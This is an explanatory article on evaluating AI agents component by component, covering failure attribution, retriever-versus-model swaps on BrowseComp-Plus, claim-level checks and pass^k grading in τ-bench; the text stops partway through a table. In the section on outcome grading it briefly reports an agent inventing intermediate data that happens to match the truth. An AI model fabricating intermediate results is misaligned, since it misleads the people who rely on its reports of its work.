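# Evaluating AI agents component by component and locating the cause of wrong answers

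## Agents, their components and what counts as a cause

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can search, call tools and act on the results until it finishes a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software and work through spreadsheets. When an agent gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in a search that returned the wrong document, in the model's reading of the right one, in a tool, or in the ordinary code that connects these parts. Component-level evaluation means testing the parts separately. Failure attribution means identifying the component or step responsible for a particular failed run.

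This difficulty predates language-model agents. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied an image-captioning system with three machine-learning components in sequence. Errors in one component could grow or disappear before they reached the caption, which made it hard to tell from the caption alone which component was at fault. Evaluation practice has been slow to change. *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis in which over 66% of studies relied almost exclusively on overall accuracy or success rates.

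### How a run proceeds

The simplest way to connect a language model to a collection of documents is a fixed pipeline. A search component, the retriever, fetches a set number of passages for the user's question, and the model writes its answer from them. If the passages are poor, the model cannot search for better ones. In an agent, the model controls the search (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). At every step it chooses whether to retrieve, reason, call a tool or stop, and it writes its own queries based on what it has already found.

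A run is one execution of an agent on one task, and it starts with a request. Typically the model searches, reasons over the documents it finds, and then writes a tool call, which consists of the name of a function and the arguments to pass to it. Software executes the call and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and chooses its next step, which may be another search, another call or the final answer.

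Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the loop in one line. Let g be the goal and τ(t) the history up to step t, which holds all the recorded reasoning, actions and observations so far. Then

a(t+1) ~ π( · | g, τ(t) )

where a(t+1) is the next action, π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the sign ~ marks a random draw. Because the action is a draw, the same history can lead to different actions, and a single rerun proves little. And because each draw depends on the whole history, a bad document from step 2 can still affect the choice at step 20.

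The model only turns text into more text. Everything else in the loop belongs to the harness, the software around the model. The harness consists of prompts, settings, context management (how much of the history the model sees), tool connections and control flow. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concludes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

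The same model can score very differently under different harnesses. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models under three harnesses on the same 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5 passed 34% of them under a harness called MiniSWE and 45% under OpenHands. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 40% under Terminus2 but only 19% under MiniSWE, a score that readers would probably blame on the model if they saw it alone.

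A component is any part of an agent that engineers can test or replace separately: the retriever, the model, a tool, the memory, or the router that decides where a request goes. A trace is the stored record of a run, and a span is one timed entry in it, such as a single model call or tool call. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, counted about 3.3 spans per turn in part of the log of a live business-analysis agent, so a trace can be short. In the agent's normal chat mode, turns with no recorded thinking step failed 15.7% of the time, while turns with one never failed. Ren and Ahn warn that such gaps accompany failure but do not necessarily cause it. For example, a turn that crashed early for some other reason would also lack the step.

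### A refund that should have been a credit

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. A passenger buys a $90 ticket on Monday, cancels it on Thursday and asks the airline's AI assistant for her money back. Under the airline's current policy, passengers get cash refunds only if they cancel within 24 hours of booking, and travel credit after that. Last year's policy allowed cash refunds for seven days, and the old page is still in the document collection.

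1. The passenger's request reaches the assistant.
2. The model searches for the refund policy, and the retriever returns last year's page.
3. The model reasons that three days is less than seven, so the airline owes her $90 in cash.
4. The model calls the refund tool with the correct booking number and amount.
5. The tool accepts the call, pays $90 and reports success.
6. The assistant tells the passenger that the policy entitled her to a cash refund and that the money is on its way.

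She was entitled to a credit. The reasoning in step 3 is sound given the page, the call in step 4 is well formed, and the answer in step 6 is wrong. Checks on the run disagree accordingly:

| Check | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, by topic | Does the page cover refunds for cancelled tickets? | Pass |
| Retrieval, by version | Is it the policy now in force? | Fail |
| Reasoning | Does the conclusion follow from the page? | Pass |
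| Tool call | Does the function exist, and do its arguments match the booking? | Pass |
| Grounding | Does the retrieved page support the final answer? | Pass |
| Final answer | Does it agree with the current policy? | Fail |
| End state | Does the database show a credit and no cash payment? | Fail |

The last two rows are outcome scores, which grade only the final answer or final state. Anthropic prefers to grade the final state where there is one, since an agent can report a booking that does not exist in the database. The retrieval and tool-call rows are component scores, which grade one component's own output. The same page passes one retrieval row and fails the other, which shows how much the score depends on the exact question.

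Judging the whole path is different again. *AgentAtlas* (2026), a scheme for classifying agent behavior, separates the correctness of the outcome, the quality of the path, and the quality of "control decisions", its term for whether the agent should act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover at a given moment. Someone applying this scheme to the refund run might object that the assistant paid out money without confirming the date on the page, an objection that no row in the table covers.

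It is easy to build a set of checks that the refund run above would pass despite its error. Anthropic's guide includes a sample configuration for a refund agent, meant only to illustrate types of grader. Its graders check, among other things, whether the response was grounded in the policy the agent fetched, whether the agent verified the customer's identity, whether it processed a refund of at most $100 and sent a confirmation, and whether the refund went through. With an identity check and a confirmation message added, the refund run would pass all of these checks. The configuration would miss the error because nothing in it compares the agent's answer with a correct policy that the agent did not choose.

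Ren and Ahn found a similar blind spot in practice. They judged 107 conversations with their business-analysis agent, and at least one of their checks flagged 55 of them. The checks on execution, which test whether steps completed and answers arrived, flagged only 6 of those 55. The sample deliberately overrepresented hard conversations, so 55 in 107 does not estimate how often the product fails.

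There are good reasons to grade only outcomes. Agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee, so Anthropic considers it often better to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took". Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful runs in their collection contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. A strict step-by-step grader would have marked those runs down.

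However, an agent can reach a right answer through a faulty process. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) mentions an agent that invents intermediate data that happens to match the truth. An outcome score can also be misleading for reasons that have little to do with the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults in the test and moved to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Because both changes were made together, one cannot tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed to the rise.

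### Stages in series

Suppose the airline tests three stages. The retriever finds the right policy for 90% of questions, the model reasons correctly 85% of the time, and the tool call is right 95% of the time. If a run succeeds only when all three stages succeed, and if errors at the stages are independent of each other, then the success rate for whole runs is

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.73

Even with three respectable scores, more than a quarter of customers get the wrong result. Longer chains fail much more often. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates that a model that gets 99% of steps right would complete 90.4% of ten-step tasks and 36.6% of hundred-step tasks.

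If the two assumptions behind this arithmetic held, improving the reasoning would help the airline most. Perfect reasoning would raise the total to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for perfect retrieval and 0.77 for perfect tool calls. Real agents violate both assumptions, so this ranking is unreliable.

Independence is the easier one to examine. If the three failures always fall on different runs, the failure rates add up (10 + 15 + 5 = 30%) and the total is 0.70. If they all fall on the same hard questions, only 15% of runs fail and the total is 0.85. The three component scores therefore give a range of possible totals, and 0.73 is one value in it. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, tested agents that work out sales tax in five stages and, for this reason, used the product of stage accuracies only as a reference point. The true figure is higher than the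 product when errors cluster on hard cases, and lower when errors are scattered or when handovers between stages introduce new ones.

The probability that every stage is right always equals the chance that retrieval is right, times the chance that reasoning is right *given* right retrieval, times the chance that the call is right *given* both. Separate tests rarely measure those conditional probabilities. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out in its derivation that they need not equal the success rates of stages tested alone. For example, an airline that gives its model the correct policy for every test question measures the model's success rate across all questions, but the questions on which the real retriever succeeds may be easier.

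Accuracy also depends on what passes between stages. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) held the stages, the number of calls and the budget fixed and varied only the message that one stage sends to the next. Pipelines lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy as a result. Tests of each stage in isolation would miss such a loss because it arises between stages.

The other assumption, that one wrong stage ruins the run, is false more often than one might expect. If the passenger had cancelled after three hours, she would have received cash under both last year's policy and this year's, so the stale page would have done no harm. If half of the retriever's mistakes are harmless in this way, the airline's total rises from 0.73 to 0.77, even though no component has improved.

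Agents also fix some of their own mistakes. Duan and colleagues identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks, and the agents fixed 725 of them without outside help. They fixed 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, with the median fix taking two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Fixing only some of the errors in a task seems to have helped very little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18.0% where they fixed some and 20.6% where they fixed none.

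Harnesses also repair errors by checking a stage's output and asking for another attempt. Santos gives the adjusted accuracy of a stage as p + (1 − p)q, where p is the accuracy at the first attempt and q is the chance that the check detects an error and the retry fixes it. With p = 0.85 and q = 0.4, the stage's accuracy rises to 0.91. But only errors that the check can detect contribute to q, and a wrong record in the right format, such as the airline's refund call, passes the check.

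Santos tested this by injecting faults. When he forced a worker to time out, the harness restarted it. In the version where one worker did all five stages, this raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.88 but used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). When he planted a single well-formed but false record, accuracy fell in every version that used one or more workers. Multiplying the stage scores together would not predict that a detected failure at one stage could improve the final answer while an undetected one made it worse.

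Later stages can spoil good work too. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, keeps the two effects apart. Let p be the accuracy before an added step, c the share of wrong answers that the step corrects, and γ the share of right answers that it corrupts. Then

accuracy afterwards = p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)c

Reitich had Llama 3.2 and Mistral each solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing the other's worked solutions. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674. After seeing Llama 3.2's solutions, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 0.346 to 0.852.

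Under the formula, whether a component improves accuracy can depend on the rest of the system, which makes it hard to give the component a fixed grade. Suppose the airline adds a reviewing step that corrects 40% of wrong answers but makes 5% of right answers wrong. This step would raise accuracy from 73% to 80% in one system but lower it from 95% to 92% in another.

### Four things people call the cause

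People who investigate failed runs use the word "cause" for at least four different things, and the refund run pulls them apart.

One is the first visible mistake, the earliest point at which a reader or a monitor could notice that something is wrong. Steps 2 to 5 of the refund run produce no error message, so the mistake may be noticed only when somebody compares the final answer with the current policy. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents and found that the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, while the first observable sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one run, an agent tried at step 2 to move into a project folder. The command failed silently, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, and the command that produced it was correct.

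The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. In the refund run it is step 2, because the same careful reasoning leads to a credit when given this year's page. Naming a decisive step is a claim about a run that never happened, and the strength of that claim depends on how researchers check it. Zhao and colleagues had a model draft the labels, then had two people review each failed run and finalize the labels. The reviewers agreed well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94). Their agreement is evidence that careful readers reach the same judgment, but nobody reran the agents with the steps corrected to see whether they would succeed.

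Even correctly identifying the decisive step does not show which component caused the wrong answer. Step 2 includes the model's query, the retriever's ranking and an old page left in the collection, and changing any one of them might have corrected the answer.

An engineering team with limited time usually wants instead to find the component whose repair would help most often, which depends on many runs rather than one. If stale pages cause one complaint in a hundred and faulty reasoning causes thirty, the model is the better component to work on, even though the retrieval step was decisive for this passenger.

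Nushi and colleagues measured how much fixing each component of their image captioning system would improve it. They paid crowd workers to correct one component's output at a time, ran the remaining components on the corrected output, and had other workers rate the captions. Fixes to the object detector improved the system by 18%, fixes to the language model by 3%, and fixes to the component that ranks the finished captions by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker.

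Some repairs made the output worse. In one image, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. With the list corrected, the language model, which rated a teddy bear in glasses as improbable, produced a caption about a person that was less accurate than the original. The component that most needs repair can also depend on how a team divides the work. When Santos gave all five tax stages to one worker, 23 of its 56 failures began at the choice of jurisdiction. With a separate worker for each stage, only 6 of 46 failures began there, and 39 began at the last stage, where a worker had to reconcile the others' results.

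Finally, "cause" can mean the party that should have caught the error. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, insists on recording separately which party introduced a defect, which passed it on, which detected it and which had a duty to reject it. In her example, which resembles the airline's, a planning agent picks an obsolete software interface, a coding agent implements it faithfully, and a checking agent reports that the result does not work. The checker detected the defect. The planner is the most likely source, but responsibility may shift again if the document index gave it outdated documentation. If nobody asked the checker to look for outdated interfaces, it had no duty to do so, even if it was able to.

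In the refund case, whether the tool failed depends on what the airline specified. If the specification required the tool to check eligibility against the current policy, it failed in step 5. If the specification covered only the booking number and the amount, the tool worked as specified, and responsibility may have lain with whoever was supposed to take down last year's page. The trace of the run can settle this only if it also records who was responsible for each check.

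## Telling retrieval failures from reasoning failures on a fixed document collection

In the refund run, the search returned an outdated page and the model read it correctly. An evaluator who wants to tell search faults from reading faults across hundreds of runs has to know beforehand which documents each question requires. On the live web nobody knows this, because pages appear and disappear and commercial search engines do not disclose how they rank results. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents and labels the ones an agent needs for each question.

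### Building the collection

The questions come from BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions whose answers are easy to check but very hard to find. One asks for a publication from before June 2023 that touches on culinary innovation and has three authors, among them a former assistant professor in West Bengal. (The answer is a work on the science of bread.)

Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer and asked it for web pages that supported each clue. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 produced no usable evidence and 137 more because they could not download every page. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours on the remaining 1,005 questions, marking the passage that justified each clue and looking for replacements where the evidence was insufficient. After this review, 830 questions remained.

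Each question has on average 6.1 "evidence documents", which an agent needs to answer it. Of these, an average of 2.9 are "gold documents", which contain the answer. To make the search hard, the team had GPT-4o break every question into about seven smaller queries and added the pages that Google returned for them. The collection holds 100,195 documents.

The documents, the questions and the search tool stay the same from test to test. The tool returns the five best matches, cut to their first 512 tokens. Researchers can then change the model and keep the retriever, or the reverse. They measure:

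- accuracy, the share of answers that an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) accepts as matching the reference answer;
- evidence recall, the share of evidence documents that the agent's searches returned at any point in the run;
- the number of searches per question;
- calibration error, the gap between the confidence the agent states and how often it is right;
- citation quality, meaning how many of the cited documents are evidence (precision) and how much of the evidence the answer cites (recall).

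Accuracy is the only outcome score, and citation quality is a poor guide to it. With the same retriever, Claude Opus 4 and the open model gpt-oss-120B each found about half of the evidence. Opus 4 cited 72% of what it found and gpt-oss cited 56%, yet gpt-oss answered more questions correctly (43% against 36%). Citations make an answer easier for a person to verify, but they are weak evidence of whether the model reasoned well.

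### Swapping the retriever

The main comparison is between two retrievers, BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a dense retriever. It converts queries and documents into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's, so it can find a document that paraphrases the query. In a later version of the work, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) also ran each model without search. All figures are percentages.

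| Model | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, dense | Evidence recall, BM25 | Evidence recall, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 16.4 | 36.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 23.0 | 50.8 |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 56.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 61.7 | 79.0 |

The dense retriever raised every model's score, adding 14 points for GPT-5 and 21 for GPT-4.1. It also reduced GPT-5's searches from 23.2 to 21.7 per question. Changing the model made a larger difference. With the dense retriever, GPT-5 scored 35 points higher than GPT-4.1.

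Since only the retriever changed within each row, the retriever caused the difference in accuracy. But whether BM25 as a method was at fault is another matter. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, suspected its settings. In BM25, a query word that occurs f times in a document adds to the document's score in proportion to

f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL/A))

where L is the document's length and A the average length in the collection. The setting k controls how quickly repetitions stop counting, and b controls how strongly the formula penalizes long documents. The usual defaults (k = 0.9, b = 0.4) suit short passages, whereas documents in BrowseComp-Plus average more than 5,000 words. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count 1.7 times as much as one occurrence under the default, and 7.4 times as much when k = 25.

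When Hsu and colleagues set k = 25 and b = 1, GPT-5.4's accuracy on 100 of the questions rose from 64% to 82%. They chose these values using questions from the same benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other collections. They also let the agent browse further down the ranking than the top five. In this harness, called Pi-Serini, GPT-5 with BM25 scored 74.6% on the full benchmark, compared with 73.0% for the original GPT-5 runs with the dense retriever, graded by the same judge.

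Swapping retrievers therefore compares them only as configured. A team that took the original 14-point gap as proof that word matching cannot do this job might have replaced a retriever that mainly needed new settings and a better way to browse its results. Which retriever does best also depends on the documents. *T-Search* (2026) tested different retrievers with the same search agent. BM25 came last on BrowseComp-Plus but first on two other collections.

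### Handing over the right documents

Oracle substitution replaces one component's output with a known correct one to see whether the final answer improves. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the labelled documents for each question and no search tool. It answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when it searched with the dense retriever. Annotators reviewed the remaining 6.5% and confirmed that the documents answered those questions, so the model made these errors despite having the evidence it needed.

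The other 58 points may reflect more than the retriever's failures, because giving the model the documents also spares it from writing queries, deciding when to stop searching, and picking the useful page out of many plausible ones. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% when given the documents and 10.4% when it had to search, but it searched less than once per question on average, so a better retriever would have helped it little. Chen and colleagues concluded that such models mainly lack the ability to combine reasoning with search.

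Supplying the correct material in stages locates a failure more precisely. *DocScope* (2026), a test of reading long documents, gave models the right pages, then the right regions of those pages, and then the facts in those regions. Extracting the facts was the main bottleneck, which supplying everything at once would have hidden. In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026), most models scored between 67% and 91% when given every fact they needed, so a much lower score on the full task suggests that the search is at fault. Researchers apply the same idea to tool use by supplying a correct plan. They can also remove a component, as *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) did on 5,000 questions.

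### How much of the gap remains

In August 2025 the best score on BrowseComp-Plus was GPT-5's 70.1%, 23 points below what GPT-4.1 scored when it was given the documents. An agent built on GPT-5-mini scored 80% that November, according to leaderboard data from Tevatron, an open-source search project. In May 2026 Hsu and colleagues reached 83.1% with GPT-5.5 and BM25. By the autumn, two more systems built on GPT-5.5, described in *Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) and *JevGPT* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026), had each answered 751 of the 830 questions correctly. Their score of 90.5% was 3 points below GPT-4.1's score with the documents provided.

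This comparison probably makes the search agents look somewhat better than they are. The 93.5% mark came from GPT-4.1, and a newer model given the same documents might well score higher. Newer models may also have memorized some answers. GPT-5 got 26% right without searching, and Chen and colleagues suspected that it had been trained on BrowseComp.

Splitting an agent into "retriever" and "model" leaves out the harness, which produced much of the recent progress. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in seven set-ups on all 830 questions. Four used ordinary BM25 as the retriever, yet their scores ranged from 77.1% to 89.9%. The set-ups differ in how the agent browses results, how much text it sees at once and how it keeps track of what it has read.

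The harness alone can also cause a run to fail. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a BrowseComp-Plus run in which GPT-5.6 Sol searched the files directly and a single command returned about 3.2 million characters. The harness passed all of them to the model, so the request exceeded the input limit and the run ended without an answer. The agent answered correctly with a revised harness that clipped oversized results and condensed the history when it grew too long.

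### Sorting answers one by one

Swaps and substitutions give averages over hundreds of questions. To diagnose a single answer, an evaluator can compare it with the passages the model received. RAGChecker, a 2024 evaluation tool, does this by splitting texts into individual claims and having a language model check which texts support which claims.

Suppose the airline's reference answer to a question about cancellations contains four claims. The retriever returns five passages that support three of those claims, so *claim recall* is 3/4. Only two of the five passages support any claim in the reference answer, so *context precision* is 2/5. The assistant's reply makes five claims, and the passages support four of them, so its *faithfulness* is 4/5. One of those four, taken from an old policy page, is false. *Noise sensitivity*, the share of the reply's claims that are wrong but supported by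 the retrieved text, is 1/5.

RAGChecker scores the retriever on claim recall and context precision, and the model on faithfulness and noise sensitivity. The refund run from the previous section shows the limits of this division. The assistant was perfectly faithful to the page it received, but its wrong claim about a cash refund would count as noise sensitivity, and so against the model. That is fair if the model ignored a date on the page, but not if the page had no date, because the model then could not have detected that the page was outdated.

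The "sufficient context" test, which Google researchers proposed in 2024, asks whether the passages taken together contain enough information for a definite answer. It needs no reference answer, so a company can apply it to live traffic. Combining it with a check on correctness gives a two-by-two table. Here is an invented one for 100 of the airline's answers:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
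| Context sufficient | 62 | 14 |
| Context not sufficient | 8 | 16 |

The 62 need no repair, though a few may be right for bad reasons. In the 14, the model apparently had what it needed but misread it, reasoned badly or was confused by irrelevant passages. But the refund run would also fall in this cell, because last year's policy gives a definite answer to the passenger's question, and the test checks only whether the passages settle the question, not whether they are true. The airline should therefore check its pages against the current policy before blaming the model for these 14.

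In the 8 cases, retrieval failed but the model still answered correctly, because it remembered the answer, guessed it or pieced it together from partial evidence. Judging by the no-search column above, this cell can hold about a quarter of all questions for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-4.1.

Many of the 16 retrieval failures also involve a second fault, because the model could have said that it did not know. Models differ greatly in this respect. With no documents, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 both got almost everything wrong, but GPT-4.1's calibration error was 74%, which means it was confident in its wrong answers, while Opus 4's was 12%.

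The airline should probably work on the model's reading before retrieval, even though the model gives more wrong answers with insufficient context (16) than with sufficient context (14). When the context is sufficient, the model answers 62 of 76 questions correctly, or 82%. If perfect retrieval gave it sufficient context for the other 24 as well, and they were no harder, it would get about 20 of them right. It already gets 8 right, so the gain is about 12. Perfect reading of the passages it already receives would gain 14. The gain from retrieval would be even smaller if the questions on which retrieval fails are harder than average, as they may well be.

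For an agent, the table has a further difficulty: what counts as its context? Pi-Serini retrieves up to 1,000 documents per search, shows the model excerpts from the top five, and lets it browse further down the list or open a document. Hamidi Rad and colleagues, whose system runs inside this harness, traced the 79 questions that GPT-5.5 got wrong and recorded how far any gold document had advanced. In 3 cases no search ever returned one. In 44 a search returned one but the model never saw an excerpt, in 9 it saw an excerpt and neither opened nor cited the document, and in 23 it opened or cited one and still answered wrongly. The same 79 errors then divide in three ways:

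| What counts as the agent's context | Gold document missing | Gold document present |
|---|---|---|
| Everything a search returned | 3 | 76 |
| Everything shown at least as an excerpt | 47 | 32 |
| Everything opened or cited | 56 | 23 |

Hamidi Rad and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem is how the agent selects and uses evidence, not retrieval. But the 44 unseen documents could also be a sign of poor ranking by the retriever. Most people would say that a retriever that returns the crucial page in 400th place has ranked it badly. Retrieving more documents does not by itself mean that the model sees them. When Hsu and colleagues increased the number of documents per search from 5 to 1,000, the share of evidence returned rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share shown to the model never exceeded 74.7%.

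Even some of the 23 may not be reasoning failures. A question needs about six evidence documents on average, and an agent that has opened one gold document may still lack the others.

### Questions with several hops

Many questions require a chain of lookups, or hops, in which each answer feeds the next query. If an agent has to find a museum's architect and then the town where she was born, a wrong town may come from a failed search for her birthplace or from a successful search for the wrong architect's birthplace. The evidence labels in BrowseComp-Plus apply to the question as a whole, so they do not distinguish these cases.

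*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), includes AgenticRAGTracer, a benchmark with annotations for the individual hops. With such labels, an evaluator testing a question about an architect's birthplace can ask who the architect was, then ask for her birthplace with her name supplied, and finally ask the full question. An agent that fails the first question has a problem with that lookup, whatever happens later. If it passes both separate lookups but fails the full question, it has trouble planning the sequence of lookups or carrying a result from one to the next.

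*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach with 1,011 multiple-choice questions about scientific papers and their citations. It divides one accuracy score into parts for retrieval, synthesis, tool calls and the management of a limited budget. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored within one point of each other on accuracy, but Opus retrieved more of the evidence and Sonnet made better use of what it found. A team comparing them on accuracy alone would see little difference and miss that the two would benefit from different repairs.

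Hop labels show where a run first departs from the expected path. They do not prove that the departure caused the wrong answer, since the agent may have recovered from it. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) makes this point about reading recorded runs in general. It therefore plants a fault at a chosen hop before the agent runs, so that its location is already known.

### When the model writes the queries

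The most serious objection to separating retrieval failures from reasoning failures is that an agent's retrieval depends partly on the model. The model bases each query on what it has already found, so the retriever or any query up to that point could have caused a document to be missed.

In BrowseComp-Plus, evidence recall with the BM25 retriever was 16% when GPT-4.1 wrote the queries and 62% when GPT-5 did. When Chen and colleagues submitted the full text of each question to BM25 as a single query, the top five results contained only 1.2% of the evidence. Evidence recall therefore measures the retriever and the model together, because it also depends on which queries the model writes and how many.

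Hsu and colleagues compared recorded runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 83% and 70% respectively with the same tools. When GPT-5.5 found no support for a guess about the answer, it tended to drop the guess and return to the clues in the question. Opus 4.7 often kept searching for the same weak candidate. It also made half as many searches (6.8 per question against 13.5), and they returned less of the evidence. An evaluator who looked only at which documents were missing would record a retrieval failure, although the mistake was staying with a bad hypothesis.

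Hamidi Rad and colleagues improved the queries directly. Before the agent starts, their system splits the question into about ten clues, searches for each separately with the same BM25 index, and gives the agent the five best documents. Accuracy with GPT-5.5 rose from 83.1% to 90.5%. This is good evidence that the opening queries had been limiting the agent's accuracy, but better queries may not account for the whole gain, because the system also reranks the documents with a separate model and allows each run 900 seconds, compared with 300 in the original Pi-Serini runs.

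In some agents, the distinction between retrieval and reasoning failures disappears. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives the agent the BrowseComp-Plus documents as plain files, with no index, and lets it search them with terminal commands. There is no retriever to test, so if the agent misses a document, its own commands failed to find it.

When an agent has a retriever, the objection limits what swapping it can show, but the swap is still informative. Replacing BM25 with the dense retriever caused the rise in accuracy for every model in the table above. But the model writes different queries once the new retriever returns different documents, so GPT-5's 14-point gain combines the effects of the new retriever and the different queries. To separate them, an evaluator could save the queries from a failed run and submit them to another retriever. If that retriever finds the missing page,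 the original one was probably at fault. If neither retriever finds it, the queries are suspect. Tang and colleagues note that the only trace of a badly rewritten query is a weaker answer, and that finding out whether the rewrite was a mistake requires running the alternative.

### What a frozen collection leaves out

A fixed collection makes these tests repeatable, but it also changes the task. Early on, Chen and colleagues dropped 261 questions for which o3 produced no usable evidence or whose pages would not download. An agent on the live web would presumably struggle with many of the same pages, so results on the remaining questions may understate how often retrieval fails. Some relevant documents are also probably unlabelled, and an agent that relied on one would appear to have answered without sufficient context.

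The size of the collection also matters. Chen and colleagues added web pages until the collection held 9.8 million documents, nearly a hundred times as many as before, and reported that the ranking of the retrievers stayed the same. However, the gaps between them shrank. For Qwen3-32B, the dense retriever's lead over BM25 fell from 6.9 points to 1.7. The team tested only two weak models that searched once or twice per question, so the effect on a strong agent is unclear. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a collection of 553 million documents. It answered 39 of 57 questions correctly (68.4%), with a margin of error of about 12 points either way because there were so few questions.

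On the live web, GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, between its results with BM25 and with the dense retriever on the fixed collection. Nobody can tell from this score whether Google ranked the pages badly, the pages had changed or the agent could not read them, which is the reason for building a fixed collection. But tests on a fixed collection leave out timeouts, blocked visits and policies that change during a run. To learn how often such faults cause wrong answers, the airline would have to examine runs of the assistant its customers use.

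## Grading tool calls in simulated customer service

A search agent only reads, but the airline's assistant also changes records when it cancels bookings, pays refunds and issues credits. Evaluators test such an agent with invented customers and an invented database, so that it doesn't touch real accounts. A widely used test of this kind is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released in June 2024.

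### A customer with a script

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, following a private script that covers who the customer is, what they want and how they react. The agent has a written policy, tools that read the database and tools that change it. It never sees the script, so it has to ask what the customer wants.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) reproduces the script of a retail customer named Ivan Hernandez. He asks when his order will arrive. If it has not shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If that isn't possible, he wants to cancel the whole order, provided the refund goes to a gift card. Under the store's policy, agents cannot cancel part of an order, and refunds go to the original payment method. Unless Ivan paid with a gift card, a cautious agent would explain this and leave the order unchanged.

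When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one a reference solution produces. It also checks that the agent gave the customer any required information. The agent's tone and the order of its lookups do not affect the grade.

The second version, τ²-bench, kept the 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks and added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can also act. In one, the customer's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card has come loose. The agent cannot touch the phone, so it has to talk the customer through both fixes. It passes if the phone ends up connected.

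### Succeeding every time

Customers expect the same request to get the same treatment on any day. The τ-bench measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

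Suppose the airline's assistant attempts two tasks four times each, and gets the refund task right every time and the rebooking task right twice. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate, (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. For pass^2, only one of the six possible pairs of rebooking attempts contains two successes, so the result is (1 + 1/6)/2 = 0.58. For pass^3, the rebooking task scores zero because it has only two successes, so the result is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50.

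Anthropic gives a simpler calculation, in which an agent with a 75% success rate passes three attempts in a row 0.75³ = 42% of the time. This holds if every task has the same success rate. The airline's two tasks also average 75%, but their three-attempt pass rate is 50% because all the failures occur on one task.

The speed at which pass^k falls helps show whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks. In early tests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on the first attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 2% in all eight. GPT-4o must therefore have handled some tasks reliably and others badly, and an engineer would look for what the tasks it handled badly have in common.

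### Taking away the customer, or the reasoning

Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three modes to find out why agents fail them:

| Mode | What the agent receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The conversation and its own tools | Work out the repair and guide the customer through it |
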